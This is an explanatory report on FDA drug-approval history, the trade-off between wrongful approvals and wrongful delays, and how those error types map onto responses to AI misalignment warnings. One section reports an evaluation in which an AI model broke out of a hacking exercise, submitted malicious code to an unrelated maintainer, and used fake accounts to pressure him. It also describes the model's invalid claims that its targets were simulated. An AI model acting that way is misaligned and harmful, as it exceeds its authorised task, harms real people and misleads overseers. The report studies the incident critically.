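# Drug regulation's debate over wrongful approvals and deadly delays, and its lessons for acting on AI misalignment warnings

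## Drug approval and the two errors it can make

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US agency that decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. It can make two kinds of error. It can approve a harmful or useless drug, or it can reject a drug that would have helped people or delay it for years. Critics, many of them economists, have argued for decades that the agency guards far more against approving bad drugs than against delaying good ones, because the public sees who is hurt by a bad drug but never learns who died waiting for a good one.

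People who build or oversee artificial intelligence now face a similar decision. Tests sometimes find signs that an AI system is pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and someone then has to choose between holding the system back and carrying on. Whether the critics' argument about drugs applies to that choice, and which option it would favor, depends on the details of both cases, and drug regulation has a much longer record.

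### How a drug reaches the US market

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then files an investigational new drug application, which describes the animal results, how the company makes the drug and the studies it plans to run on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, part of a guide for patients, the agency has 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold, and holds are rare.

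Trials in people run through three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months to learn what dose the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. About 70 percent of drugs go on to Phase 2, in which up to several hundred patients take the drug for a few months to two years. These studies are too small to establish whether the drug works, so they mostly add safety data and help researchers design the next phase. Only about a third of drugs pass Phase 2. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. Researchers try to show that the drug benefits patients, and they have a better chance of catching side effects that are rare or slow to appear. Between 25 and 30 percent of drugs pass. Together, these rates mean that about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 pass Phase 3.

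The company then submits a new drug application, which includes everything from the animal studies to the proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the file for review. The review takes another 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their part of the file, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The company receives either an approval or a "complete response letter", which explains what is wrong with the application. A company that receives this letter can supply more evidence, ask for a hearing or give up.

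Every drug has side effects, so the agency calls a drug "safe" when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

The FDA has moved toward approving drugs on the basis of fewer trials. Its traditional default was two large controlled trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial plus supporting evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 on, approvals most often relied on one study. In February 2026, two FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one sound trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough.

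### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Before 1938 an American company could sell a drug that nobody had tested. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's online history, lists products that were legal at the time, including a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee firm began selling sulfanilamide, a drug for treating infections, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. The firm had checked the liquid's taste and colour but not whether it was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and Congress, where a reform bill had been stalled for five years, passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. The Act required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect automatically if the agency did nothing for 60 days.

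Thalidomide came under this law in September 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced the drug in 1956 as a sedative with little danger of overdose, and it went on sale in more than 40 countries, where pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The FDA gave Merrell's application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency only weeks earlier. The agency's historian, John Swann, told the story in the FDA interview *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kelsey thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and the application lacked the data she wanted on long-term toxicity. She returned it as incomplete within the 60 days. Merrell pressed her and then went to her superior, who supported her.

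Early in 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that some patients on thalidomide had developed nerve damage in their limbs. During the war she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, so she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, though nobody had yet connected it with birth defects. Late that year a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced clusters of babies with stunted or missing limbs to thalidomide. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

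The drug still harmed some children in the United States. Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it described as an investigation, and between 15,000 and 20,000 patients took it, over 600 of them pregnant. The FDA identified 17 affected American newborns. In about seven cases the parents had brought the drug in from abroad, and in the other ten or so it came from Merrell's distribution.

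Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had meanwhile been holding hearings on the price of medicines. A former company executive said at one that some products on the market did not work. The industry and the American Medical Association had opposed Kefauver's bill to tighten the FDA's control of drug testing, and the White House was unenthusiastic. So Kefauver and his staff leaked the Kelsey story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July 1962. President Kennedy gave Kelsey the government's highest civil-service award that year, as the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts. In October he signed the bill, which by then had lost its price controls.

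In the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the U.S. Congress began requiring companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug does what they claim. It defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including studies in patients. The law also prohibited anyone from selling a new drug without an approval in effect, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not act. It gave the agency 180 days, extendable by agreement, to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and told officials to refuse an application when they have too little information to tell whether the drug is safe.

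Critics of the FDA like to point out that a safety disaster led to a rule about effectiveness. *Deadly Overcaution*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, observed that thalidomide was a problem of safety and that the FDA had already kept it off the American market with its 1938 powers. The FDA does not dispute the point, and one of its officials, Bugin, describes the same sequence in *What does FDA do during review?*. Still, the 1938 powers had not stopped Merrell from handing the drug out as an experiment, and the 1962 law tightened supervision of experimental use. There was also a separate case for the effectiveness rule. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, it judged about a third of them ineffective, according to its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

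### Type I and type II errors

Writers on drug approval take their names for the two mistakes from statistics. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps until the data make it hard to believe. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error. The online course notes *AP Statistics Lectures* explain that the FDA's null hypothesis is that a new drug does not help. Approving a drug that does not help is therefore a type I error, and failing to approve one that does is a type II error.

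| | The drug is useless or does more harm than good (null true) | The drug works and is safe enough (null false) |
|---|---|---|
| **FDA approves** | Type I error: wrongful approval | Correct decision |
| **FDA refuses or postpones** | Correct decision | Type II error: wrongful delay |

The two-trial rule reduces one error but increases the other. If companies tested only inert substances, one trial would favour the product by luck 250 times in 10,000, by Prasad and Makary's figures, and two trials in a row would do so about 6 times (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). Among drugs that do work, if each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit, 10 percent fail when the FDA requires one success and 19 percent fail when it requires two out of two (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). With the design of each trial held fixed, requiring a second trial rejects nearly all the ineffective drugs that would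 pass one trial by luck, but it almost doubles the number of effective drugs that fail and adds time and expense.

Regulators and their critics use the terms type I and type II error more loosely than statisticians do. Thalidomide was by all appearances an effective sedative, so a trial that found it helped people sleep would have made no statistical error, but approving it would still have been a disaster. The null hypothesis that matters to a regulator is therefore broader than a trial's, namely that the drug does not do more good than harm. Hypothesis tests also don't account for delay, but a drug that arrives five years late is no help to the patients who needed it during those years, so writers on the FDA count postponement as well as refusal as a type II error.

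Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was a correct decision, but she could not have known in 1960 whether the drug was harmful. The application contained little evidence, and she declined to approve the drug on that basis. If thalidomide had turned out to be harmless, the same refusal on the same evidence would have been a wrongful delay.

Writers apply the labels "type I" and "type II" to these errors in opposite ways. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay on the website FDAReview.org, follows the usual convention and calls allowing a harmful drug a "type 1 error". In *The Food and Drug Administration’s Invisible Victims*, the economist Walter Williams (2018) uses "type I error" for rejecting or delaying a safe and effective drug and "type II error" for approving a dangerous one. His labels are consistent if the null hypothesis is "this drug is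 safe and effective", but they fit the law badly because the 1962 amendments put the burden of proof on the company. Both texts criticize the agency as overcautious, but a reader who missed the switch in labels would think they disagreed.

### Misalignment warnings

The labels switch again when the subject is AI. A misalignment warning is evidence that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it may or may not reflect a real danger. One came out of a test in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions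 that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) described it, the model submitted malicious code to a software maintainer unconnected to the test and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

One reading is that the test conditions produced this and ordinary use would not. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to the news site Cyber Daily, the institute also admitted that staff had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. The model also frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated.

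That last excuse did not hold up well. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulated form and found that the model gave invalid justifications for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. These findings make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as an artefact of the test, but replications of one hacking test cannot show how often the model would act like this in everyday work with its safeguards on.

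Somebody has to decide what to do in the meantime. The natural null hypothesis for such a warning is "this AI system is safe".

| | The system is in fact safe (null true) | The system is in fact dangerous (null false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-maker acts on the warning** | Type I error: false alarm | Correct decision |
| **Decision-maker does not act** | Correct decision | Type II error: miss |

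Approving a harmful drug and ignoring a true warning about an AI system are the same sort of mistake, since both leave something dangerous in use. But the first is a type I error and the second is a type II error. If a government made AI developers prove their systems safe before release, the null hypothesis would instead be that a system is unsafe. Ignoring a true warning would then be a type I error, and acting on a false one would be a type II error.

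To avoid confusion, this report uses names instead of numbers for the errors from here on. A *wrongful approval* lets a harmful or useless drug onto the market, and a *wrongful delay* refuses or postpones a drug that works and is safe enough. A *false alarm* is acting on a misalignment warning about a safe system, and a *miss* is failing to act on a warning about a dangerous one.

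## Why approved drugs bring blame and delayed drugs do not

Critics who say that the FDA leans towards wrongful delay seldom accuse its staff of incompetence or bad faith. They argue that anyone in the same job would lean the same way, because a wrongful approval gets officials into trouble and a wrongful delay usually does not. The argument has four premises:

1. When an approved drug harms people, others can trace the harm to the drug.
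2. People who die waiting for a drug, and their families, do not know what they missed.
3. Officials try to avoid blame.
4. Blame follows harm that people can trace.

The conclusion is that officials demand more evidence before approving a drug than patients' welfare warrants.

### Who made the argument

In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said he could not find one case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals had been too frequent to count. In the remarks, which CEI quotes, he said the message to his staff was clear: they would probably be investigated if they approved a controversial drug, but not if they rejected it.

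Schmidt had been through such hearings himself. In a 1985 oral history interview for the FDA, he recalled going to the Senate as a new commissioner, expecting to explain how the agency approved drugs, and instead facing charges from some of his own employees. He said that answering them took weeks of senior officials' time that could have gone to approving drugs. His claim about Congress soon went out of date. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress held hearings on slow approvals in 1979, and the FDA responded with a "fast track" for important drugs.

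The economists Milton and Rose Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in their 1980 book *Free to Choose*, in a passage that the Center of the American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA* reprints. They asked readers to imagine being the official who decides whether to approve a drug. If you approve another thalidomide, your name is on every front page. If you refuse a drug that would have saved many lives, the families of the dead never find out, and the only people who know are a few disgruntled scientists and the manufacturer, whom the public dismisses as greedy. The Friedmans thought that replacing the staff would not help, since the pressure came with the job. Milton Friedman had already called for abolishing the FDA in a 1973 *Newsweek* column. He compared readers who replied that they would rather keep the agency and change how it behaved to someone who wants a cat that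 barks.

Sam Kazman made the same case for CEI in *Deadly Overcaution* (1990) and added a question: if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday waiting for it? He wanted a government office or a scientific body to publish an estimate with each major approval, so that there would at least be a figure for these deaths. In 1989 he proposed this to Frank Young, then the FDA commissioner. Young agreed that someone could make the estimates but suggested that it be done outside the agency.

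Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, led its 1982 review of human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria, the first drug of its kind. In an article for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, he recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong later. Miller waited until the supervisor went on vacation, then got the signature from the supervisor's boss.

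The story supports the critics less than they suppose. According to Miller's later account for the Cato Institute, the drug was approved after five months, so the supervisor's nervousness delayed it by about one month, and the more senior official was willing to sign. There may also have been better reasons to wait than the one the supervisor gave. The news site Coda Story reported that the approval rested on trials with fewer than 400 participants and that nobody investigated why seven of them had withdrawn, though Miller says the trials involved thousands of diabetics.

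### Vioxx and the harm that approval can hide

The chance of tracing a harm to a drug depends largely on how common the harm is without the drug. The limb defects thalidomide caused were otherwise so rare that a cluster stood out. When a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, the harm is much harder to trace.

Vioxx, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold for arthritis, was such a drug. The FDA approved it in 1999. VIGOR, a large trial whose results reached the agency in June 2000, found heart attacks in 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Vioxx's label gained a warning in 2002. In September 2004 another Merck trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks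 and strokes in patients on Vioxx than in those on a placebo after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

Meanwhile, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, had led a study of 1.39 million members of the Kaiser Permanente health system, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that in this study, the odds of serious coronary heart disease were 1.47 times as high for patients on ordinary doses of Vioxx as for those on celecoxib, a similar painkiller, and 3.58 times as high for patients on larger doses.

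Graham applied his study's risks to the number of Vioxx prescriptions and estimated that the drug had caused nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths nationwide. In his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he called that figure extremely conservative and gave the Senate a second estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases, based on the higher risks in Merck's own two trials. He said 30 to 40 percent of those cases had probably been fatal. *The Lancet* published the study in 2005 with almost the same range of cases.

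The death toll is less certain than the number of cases. The Los Angeles Times (2004) calculated from Graham's figures that 26,000 to 55,600 people had died, and reported that his superior at the FDA disputed the figures. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* also puts the number of heart attacks at about 100,000, but the number of deaths at only 10,000. The death estimates differ mostly because they are based on different fatality rates. In the Kaiser study, 27 percent of cases were fatal, which is much closer to Graham's assumption than to the rate of about 10 percent implied by the lower estimate.

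None of these estimates can show which patients the drug harmed. If ordinary doses multiplied the risk by 1.47, then of every 147 users who had a heart attack, about 100 would have had one on celecoxib too, and no doctor could tell them from the other 47. Such a pattern takes time to detect even in large sets of medical records. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a 2026 study of British patients, found that the added risk from Vioxx (rofecoxib) became statistically detectable only after the drug had been on the market for three years.

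Another case, besides Vioxx, was a class of drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to steady irregular heartbeats. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that these drugs killed about 50,000 Americans a year. An early trial of one such drug had recorded nine deaths among patients taking it and one among those on a placebo, but nobody published the trial. Patients taking these drugs already had heart trouble, so their deaths would not have seemed unusual.

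These cases also weaken the claim in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* that wrongful approvals tend to correct themselves. The paper argues that injured patients complain, sue and damage the maker's reputation, while a wrongful delay can go on for years without anyone objecting. Vioxx, however, stayed on the market for five years, and it took a placebo-controlled trial to remove it.

The FDA was eventually blamed for Vioxx, after someone had estimated how many people the drug had harmed. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Graham said the agency could not protect the country from another such drug. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA’s Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public* reports that he compared the toll to two to four jumbo jets crashing every week for five years. The comparison fits his count of cases, between 340 and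 530 a week, better than his count of deaths, at most 210 a week. But it gave senators a picture of the harm without anyone having to identify a single victim. Kazman hoped that published estimates would do the same for people who died waiting for drugs to be approved.

### AIDS patients knew what they were waiting for

AIDS patients in the 1980s were an exception to the claim that people waiting for a drug do not know what they are missing. They followed the trials, knew the names of the experimental compounds and smuggled some of them in from abroad. A Cato Institute paper quotes a spokesman who said he took ten calls a day from people who wanted treatment and whose doctors could only tell them to wait for the studies. In October 1988 activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. According to CEI, it was the first time people harmed by the agency's delays had confronted it in a crowd.

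Around this time the FDA made it easier for patients to get promising drugs before approval, let individuals import small amounts of unapproved medicines, and began accepting data from trials run by community clinics. A senior official later said that the agency had been "protecting people to death" and that HIV patients had woken it up. In *The Political Economy of ‘Innovative’ Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, Davis and Abraham (2013) quote the remark but doubt that patients deserve most of the credit.

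They have some grounds for doubt. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days in March 1987, a year and a half before the demonstration. European regulators also sped up without any comparable protest. Britain's processing time for a new drug fell from 154 working days in 1989 to 67 in 1993, and Sweden and Germany cut their approval times by about half or more. Davis and Abraham found that pharmaceutical companies had pressed for these changes, with patients playing little or no part. The Friedmans had named the manufacturer as one of the few parties who would know about a wrongful delay, but they assumed that nobody would listen to it, whereas European governments did. A company whose drug is stuck in review knows what it is losing each month and has the money to complain.

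Kazman accepted that AIDS was an exception and put it down to the political power of gay Americans. Miller thought organised patients had pushed their drugs ahead of others that might have done more for public health. In his view, officials were still trying to avoid blame, but now from patients.

AIDS patients also knew they were waiting for drugs, though they didn't know whether the drugs would help. An FDA official in the same Cato Institute paper cautioned that the compounds examined so far had slowed the virus but not fully suppressed it. Someone denied a useless drug can be as visible and angry as someone denied a good one. So if visible suffering influences officials, it can lead them to approve a drug too early.

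### An agency with several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has questioned whether blame for the FDA's decisions comes mainly from one side. In his 2010 book *Reputation and Power* he argued that FDA officials protect the agency's reputation among several audiences, including Congress, doctors, scientists, drug companies and patients. These groups notice different mistakes. An approval is hard to reverse without admitting an error, so the agency gains by waiting for more evidence. But waiting hurts its reputation with people who want the drug, and does more harm when those people are well organised.

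Carpenter had tested part of this account in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), which examined 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Approval came sooner when the disease received more media coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. This is a correlation, and diseases that attract money and coverage may also attract better drugs. Still, it is hard to explain if the FDA is equally cautious about every drug. If Carpenter is right, the FDA should be slowest to approve drugs for patients who are scattered and quiet. Davis and Abraham point out that the theory does not settle whether decisions that protect the agency's reputation are also good for patients' health.

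Schmidt's recollections fit this picture better than his 1974 remark does. In the FDA interview, he recalled that industry accused the agency of taking too long, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused it of approving unsafe drugs. He once asked his staff whether they were somehow approving very bad drugs very slowly. He also saw some wisdom in an old FDA saying that equal criticism from both sides means the agency is probably in the right place. The saying is a poor guide if the critics are right, because people who do not know that delay harmed them cannot add to the criticism.

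In the same interview, Schmidt, who was a cardiologist, said that the FDA's cardiovascular division had approved nothing "in year after year after year" and that caution was not the reason. He credited the division's later breakup with improving matters. By his account, one badly functioning office caused at least part of the delay in approving heart drugs, which critics often cite as proof that the agency's incentives slow approvals.

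Reviewers have also reported pressure to approve drugs. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Nader founded, surveyed FDA medical officers in the late 1990s about the previous three years. Eight said that someone, usually their office director, had told them not to present opinions or data to an advisory committee when doing so might have made approval less likely. They described 14 such occasions. Nine officers reported 23 inappropriate phone calls about drugs under review, usually from the company. The group wanted stricter standards and the numbers are small, but the reports come from several reviewers, whereas Miller's story is about a single supervisor.

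### Two experiments on how people weigh harm

Blame may not be the only reason for excessive caution. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. They then asked people for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

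Someone who cared only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9, and those who showed this reluctance would tolerate about 5 on average, so they would turn down a vaccine that cut the risk of death by 40 percent. Participants gave similar answers when asked to decide as policy-makers for large numbers of children. They became more reluctant when Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine's deaths would all occur in a susceptible group that no available test could identify, although this did not change the overall risk.

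Psychologists call this omission bias, a tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. The participants showed it even though they knew both death rates and had no hearing to fear. If reviewers share the bias, they could be overcautious even when the victims of delay are visible, and publishing estimates of deaths from delay would only partly correct it. Whether the bias favors approval or refusal also depends on what happens by law if the FDA does nothing. Under the 1938 law the FDA had to act to refuse a drug, but since 1962 it has had to act to approve one.

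Deciding about a hypothetical vaccine is very different from reviewing a drug, and the participants were not trained reviewers. The psychologists Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb also argued in 2003 that such studies exaggerated the reluctance because of flaws in how they measured it.

People also tend to do more for a particular person than for a number of anonymous ones, which is called the identifiable-victim effect. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* relies on something like it in an imagined scene where television crews film "little Tommy" in his hospital bed after a new drug makes him ill. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants five dollars and a chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14.

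Later studies found a much weaker effect or none. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The effect appeared mainly when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment online with about 1,000 people and found no effect, though the donations in their version were hypothetical.

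The critics should therefore not rely heavily on sympathy for a particular victim like Tommy. Their argument does not need it, because blame depends on knowing what caused a harm. Donors in these experiments decided whom to help, whereas a congressional committee asks who was at fault. It can ask that about a total number of victims as easily as about one child, provided that someone has shown what caused the harm.

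### Traceable harm and statistical harm

Approval and delay can both cause harm that nobody can trace to a particular decision. Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, cut deaths among hospitalized heart attack patients by 18 percent, according to CEI. Of every 100 such patients who died without it while the FDA was considering the application, about 18 would have lived had they received it, but nobody can say which 18. Nor can anyone identify the 47 excess heart attacks in every 147 among Vioxx users. In both cases, only a comparison between groups of patients reveals the harm.

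| | People can trace the harm | Only statistics reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Approving a drug** | Babies with limb defects after thalidomide | Extra heart attacks among Vioxx users |
| **Delaying a drug** | AIDS patients waiting for drugs they could name | Heart attack patients who died without streptokinase |

The critics are right that the harms of approving a drug are usually easier to trace than the harms of delaying one. A patient who takes a drug has a prescription record, and a strange reaction soon afterwards points to the drug. A patient who never received it has no such record. But there are large exceptions for both approvals and delays, and they change what the argument predicts. If officials respond to blame, and blame follows traceable harm, they would worry too much about rare and striking side effects and too little about small increases in common diseases. They would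 also be too slow to approve drugs that modestly reduce deaths from a common illness, and much quicker when patients or companies know exactly what they are waiting for.

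## What the drug-lag studies measured

If FDA officials demand too much evidence, useful drugs are likely to reach American patients late or not at all. From the early 1970s, economists and pharmacologists tried to measure the delay and the harm it caused. Some compared the number of new drugs before and after the 1962 amendments. Others compared countries, using the term "drug lag" for how much later a drug reached Americans than patients elsewhere.

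### Peltzman's price for the 1962 law

In 1973 the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study of the 1962 amendments. He measured both sides in money, using drug sales.

Peltzman began with the law's main promise, to stop people wasting money on drugs that do not work. If companies had talked doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out sooner or later, and demand for a typical new drug would have dropped after its first few years. Peltzman used prices and market shares to estimate demand shortly after a drug's introduction and again four years later. He found little difference, as the political scientist David Seidman explained in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Peltzman concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs, so the law could save only about $100 million a year.

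He weighed this against losses of $300 to $400 million a year from useful drugs that never appeared and from information that companies could no longer give to doctors. He added about $50 million for higher prices, since fewer new drugs were competing with the old ones. That left a net loss of $250 to $350 million a year. Peltzman compared this to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions, as quoted by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, where Casey Mulligan has since returned to the question with newer data.

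Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He weighed the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm from getting major advances late, and suggested that Americans would probably gain by accepting more such disasters in exchange for faster access.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, whose subcommittee questioned Peltzman in 1973, objected that sales do not show what a drug is worth. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often but that, according to most experts, should hardly ever have been used. Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, shared Peltzman's low opinion of the FDA but made the same criticism, noting that worthless and even harmful patent medicines had once been extremely profitable.

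This objection is fundamental because Peltzman's method only works if doctors learn from experience which drugs are useless. A doctor who sees some patients recover and others not can seldom tell what the drug contributed. If doctors never find out that a drug is useless, demand for it holds steady and Peltzman's test shows no waste. His finding that doctors had wasted so little is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's later review, in which about a third of the older drugs were judged ineffective.

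Economists also had technical complaints. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) were among those who challenged Peltzman's method, in a comment with the same title as his article, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. An economist on the staff of a government panel that reviewed the FDA in the 1970s thought the available evidence could not support any firm judgment about how the amendments had affected consumers.

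### How much of the decline the law caused

The largest cost Peltzman estimated was the loss of new drugs, and nobody disputes that new drugs became scarcer. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, a review of the economic research by Danzon and Keuffel (2014), reports the number of new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active molecule is new to the market. American and foreign companies introduced 233 in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966 and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

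Researchers disagree about what caused the decline in new drugs. Donald Kennedy, who ran the FDA in the late 1970s, pointed out that it had begun some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries had seen a similar decline. The economist Peter Temin argued that some of the drug companies' added caution was voluntary, because the public wanted safer drugs after thalidomide. Gieringer accepted both points. Peltzman tried to account for other causes by modelling the number of new drugs as a response to growth in demand, and found that the relationship changed with the amendments. But the thalidomide scandal could explain a change at that date as easily as the law that followed it.

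In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas devised a better test by comparing how many new drugs the British and American industries produced for the money they spent on research. Britain had a strong drug industry, had been through the same scandal and drew on the same science, but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs per unit of research spending fell to about a third of their earlier level in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as far as the British one, the amendments cut it to about half of what it would have been. Danzon and Keuffel think this may understate the law's effect, since British companies also developed drugs for the American market and had to meet its rules.

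The FDA also argued that the lost drugs did not matter. It told Nelson's subcommittee that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's criteria for importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a statistically significant shift. Grabowski and his colleagues looked at sales instead. If the law had removed only minor drugs, the share of sales going to new drugs should have fallen much less than their number. The share fell from 20 percent to 5.5 percent, roughly in proportion to the number. This evidence is useful, but it again relies on what doctors prescribe as a measure of what helps patients.

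Danzon and Keuffel conclude that Peltzman may have understated the law's benefits and overstated its costs by blaming it for the whole decline, but they value his study as a framework for weighing benefits against costs. The average cost of developing a drug, they note, rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s although the formal requirements changed little, so something besides the law was making development more expensive.

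### The United States and Britain

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, and Louis Lasagna took the more direct approach of listing the 180 new drugs in nine areas of medicine that went on sale in Britain or the United States from 1962 to 1971, and looking up the dates. They reported in their 1975 book, *Regulation and Drug Development*, that 82 of the drugs had reached both countries. Britain had 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States had 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in both countries in the same year.

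They added up these leads in "drug-years", each meaning that one country had one drug for one year before the other did. Britain had 120 drug-years and the United States 59. Averaged over all 82 drugs, the difference is about nine months per drug (61 ÷ 82 = 0.74 years). The gap was wider among drugs that had reached only one of the two countries by the end of 1971. Britain had 77 of these and the United States had 21.

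The timing fits the critics' case. According to CEI, American patients got the shared drugs an average of six months earlier from 1962 to 1965, before the new law had its full effect, but an average of 15 months later from 1966 to 1971.

Such a count gives a trivial drug the same weight as a vital one, so Wardell also surveyed specialists at British teaching hospitals. He asked them what would happen to their asthma patients if they lost salbutamol, an inhaled drug then unavailable in the United States, and a similar drug, orciprenaline. They expected only a third of the patients to be unaffected and 19 percent to have a worse prognosis. These were opinions, and doctors tend to think well of the drugs they have chosen.

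His survey of doctors in Rochester bears on the claim that the victims of delay do not know what they are missing. The average respondent had heard of 1.6 out of twelve drugs available in Britain. Only six of 45 doctors in the relevant specialties had heard of salbutamol. If specialists did not know about a drug, their patients were unlikely to complain that it was unavailable.

Wardell and Lasagna also estimated deaths for one type of drug, sleeping pills. Britain approved a benzodiazepine for insomnia about five years before the United States did. Benzodiazepines are much less dangerous in overdose than barbiturates, the older pills. They used two years of American poisoning reports to calculate that at least 3,700 people had died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills during those five years. One of the new drugs had taken a third of the market in New Zealand, so they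 estimated that a third of the deaths, or about 1,200, could have been prevented. This assumes that people who would have switched were as likely to poison themselves as people who would not have. American doctors could also prescribe Valium already, a benzodiazepine approved for uses other than insomnia.

At the 1973 hearings Henry Simmons, who directed the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, said he knew of no significant foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that Americans lacked. Seidman observed that this was nearly a tautology, because the FDA would regard a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough to approve it. A year later Richard Crout, by then the bureau's director, told another Senate hearing that the agency would modify the statement and that some drugs sold abroad were potentially somewhat safer, more effective or more convenient.

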